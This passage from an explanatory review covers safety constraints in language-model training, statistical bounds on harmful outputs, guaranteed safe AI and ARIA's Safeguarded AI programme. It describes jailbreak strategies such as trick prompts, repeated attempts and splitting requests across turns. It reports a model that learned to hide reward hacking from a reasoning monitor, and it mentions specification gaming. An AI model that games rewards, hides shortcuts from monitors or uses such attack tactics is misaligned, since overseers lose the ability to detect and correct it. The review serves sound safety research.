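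The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful assistance, averaged over three training runs. The first test has 1,037 adversarial prompts.

| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limit | 8.9% |
| 10% limits, biased scorer | 7.6% |
| 10% limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% |

Refusals of legitimate requests stayed at or below 2% on 400 test queries. On HADES, a set of attacks that hide the harmful request in specially optimised images, the corrected method reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8%. That is a large improvement, but 12.8% is still above the 10% limit, which applied only to the training prompts.

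Researchers are applying the same method to agents that act in the physical world. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies that take images and written instructions as input, using a Lagrange multiplier and rescaling rewards and costs separately. It estimates the rewards and costs from simulated episodes in a learned world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. The robot can practise without accidents, but whether it stays within the cost limit depends on the accuracy of the predicted episodes as well as the cost estimates. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe to use. For example, a model might predict ordinary driving almost perfectly and still be wrong about the last half-second before a collision.

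### Average prompts and determined users

A limit on average harm is defined over prompts drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but someone who wants harmful information chooses prompts to get it.

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to one prompt in 1,000, and those prompts all contain a particular trick, such as a request to continue a fictional laboratory manual. The model easily meets a 1% limit on the average rate of harmful responses, yet anyone who knows the trick succeeds every time. If someone posts the trick online, the average rises as more people use it, even though the model hasn't changed.

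A user who doesn't know a trick can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.45% chance of success, the rate for the final Safe RLHF model, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 92%. Real attempts aren't independent. The model may refuse some requests however the user words them, but the user can also learn from each refusal.

Safe RLHF covers only single prompts and responses. In a longer conversation, a user could split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. A cost model that scores each response separately might give all of them a low cost. An agent could also cause harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. Scoring the whole conversation or task would help, if the cost model can detect the harm in it.

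### Penalizing a visible sign

A penalty can also teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Google described a case in October 2026 in its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour, such as talk of reward hacking. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended.

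In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. The frequency of hacking-related words fell by 61% during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

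Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty was what made it stop mentioning them in the first run. This was one small experiment and it didn't use a CMDP, but a Lagrangian method applies the same kind of pressure because it penalizes whatever the cost measures. A limit on how often the model mentioned hacking would have been easier to meet by the end of the penalized run, even though the model was probably hacking more.

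The risk that a model lowers its cost without reducing harm depends on how closely the cost matches the harm. Clear instructions for making a weapon are harmful in themselves, so removing them from a response makes it safer. But reasoning about a shortcut is only evidence of the shortcut, so the model can stop writing the reasoning and still take the shortcut.

Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*. Constrained reinforcement learning, however, has to train on its cost, so a developer who uses it needs at least one other measure of harm that the training never optimises.

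### Statistical bounds on harmful responses

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, is a Seldonian algorithm, so it returns a model only if the model passes a test on separate data. It trains the language model on one set of prompts, with a stricter cost limit than the real one so that the model is more likely to pass. It then generates responses to a second set and computes an upper bound on the average predicted cost,

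U = m + ts/√n,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted costs in the test, n is the number of prompts, and t depends on the confidence level.

Suppose the limit is 0 and 1,000 test responses have a mean cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2. At 95% confidence, t is about 1.65 and U is about −0.1, so the model passes. With a standard deviation of 4, U would be just above 0, and the method would return no model. Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve on earlier methods in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

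"Safe" here means that the average predicted cost is within the limit. The formula for U is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. A more serious problem is that the cost model has no natural zero. Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's extra term for safe and unsafe labels, so the training loss depends only on the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged, but the model in the example would then fail. The designer needs other evidence to decide what limit corresponds to an acceptable amount of harm.

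*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an alternative that can make an unsafe model usable by rejecting some of its outputs. A Seldonian algorithm can't adjust another developer's finished model this way. However, the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible datasets, like the 1% in the braking example.

A designer can also skip the cost model and count harmful responses. If none of three million responses is harmful, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in a million. A test of that size is feasible because a language model can answer many prompts at once. Even within that limit, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could produce up to 100 harmful responses a day.

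The test needs an automatic judge, and the judge's errors matter more for rare harms. If it wrongly flags one response in 10,000, a test of three million responses will produce about 300 false alarms, which people can check by hand. Missed harms are harder to deal with. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses at random, the bound roughly doubles. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, the test gives no bound for that kind, however many responses it includes.

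Both HC-RLHF and simple counting assume that the test prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as future prompts. A trick that appears in one in ten million ordinary prompts has a 74% chance of being absent from a test of three million. Attackers who find it later can use it as often as they like. The designer can add prompts from professional attackers, but the result then applies only to attackers who use similar methods. A sample of past prompts cannot bound the success rate of a method that nobody has tried yet, unless the designer can also prove something about every possible prompt.

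### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes certifying advanced AI systems with a quantitative guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof for the robot in the windy hall has the same three components. The world model is the robot's motion and the range of gusts, the specification is that the robot never hits a wall, and the verifier is a line of arithmetic.

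For general AI, the argument depends on four premises, and each has met objections.

The first premise is that a world model can cover every effect that matters for safety. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules from which to calculate the effects of an action. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Human societies are even harder to model. To prove that an answer about chemistry won't lead to an injury, the world model would have to predict what readers will do with the answer.

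Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model need not be complete. Its level of detail depends on the specification and the system's use, and where details are uncertain, it can cover more possibilities than could really occur. The shield for the hot-water tank did this by covering every flow within a range instead of predicting the actual one. This works for a tank because the range is narrow. If a model of people covers everything they are physically able to do, almost any useful chemistry lesson could lead to harm, and only a system that refuses to answer would pass.

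The model could also be learned. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and points to research in which the error of such a model can be measured. That would help in settings where the agent can collect data safely. But a measured error, like a test on prompts, describes only the conditions in which it was measured.

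The second premise is that a formal specification can capture harm. "The assistant doesn't manipulate its user" is hard to formalise, unlike "the aircraft stays above 300 metres". Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that safety methods based on specifying correct behaviour face fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One reply is to specify only what people can define, such as limits on pressure, voltage or access to a computer network. The resulting guarantee can be useful, but it doesn't cover manipulation and many other harms, which need other methods.

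The third premise is that a verifier can handle the system. The grid methods for neural certificates handled systems with up to about five state variables, while a language model has billions of parameters. Young also reports a proof that even simplified versions of verifying one's own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns the hardest cases, and a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check even when it is difficult to find.

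A designer can also extract a program from a neural network and verify the program instead of the network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any two numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, and nobody has a similarly short program for everything a language model does.

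The fourth premise is that developers and governments will prevent the use of powerful systems that lack a guarantee. This premise is needed because a proof about one system gives no protection from another that didn't have to pass the check. The same talk argues for a law requiring this, similar to the rule that a company can't sell a drug without quantitative evidence of its safety.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but he thinks many papers claim far too much for it. Chip designers already combine approaches, proving small components correct and running randomised tests on the larger design.

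### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most direct attempt to put the proposal into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, launched it. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

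ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's first application. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's programme thesis from May 2026, attributes these changes to two developments. Frontier AI advanced faster than the programme had expected, and timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers became less likely. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

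These changes mainly concern the fourth premise. ARIA says progress disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper can't control systems that people run without it, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to them. ARIA says it still believes in the programme's vision, and it hasn't reported any result showing that a gatekeeper is technically impossible.

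Cybersecurity also avoids much of the trouble with the first two premises. A programming language has exact rules, so a model of a program can be far more accurate than a model of a city. Useful specifications also exist, such as that a program never reads another program's memory. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. ARIA (2025) adds that results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI will soon change society.

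The programme still covers physical systems. Its list of certificates includes barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales, and one existing team is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. As the tools mature, Ammann hopes to extend them to areas such as energy and transport.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, writing proofs was a major obstacle to verified software because the work grew quickly with the size of the code. AI agents can now do much of this work, and the programme's main bet is that large numbers of them will produce verified software far faster than people can.

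Users don't have to trust the agents that write the proofs. A proof checker is a small program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, regardless of whether a mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote it. An agent could get a false proof accepted only through a flaw in the checker or its axioms. A checker can also test certificates, such as the function (7/3)^x in the cliff example, no matter who proposed them.

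The checker can't confirm assumptions about the world, such as the 0.3 chance of a step towards the edge. Making proofs easier to produce therefore strengthens the third premise of guaranteed safe AI much more than the first two. It helps the overall case most for software, where the first two premises were already plausible, and least for a chatbot, whose effects depend on its readers.

They also make errors in the specification more important. Suppose a designer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI agent could prove that it does. The designer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme develops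 ways for people to write and audit them.

AI agents can help with that work too, but a checker can't verify that a specification matches what people want. Ammann therefore lists the agents' reliability and alignment as an open question for the programme. Verifying a program also doesn't certify the agent that wrote it. An agent might deliver a correct program with a valid proof and, in the same session, send a confidential file to the wrong person.
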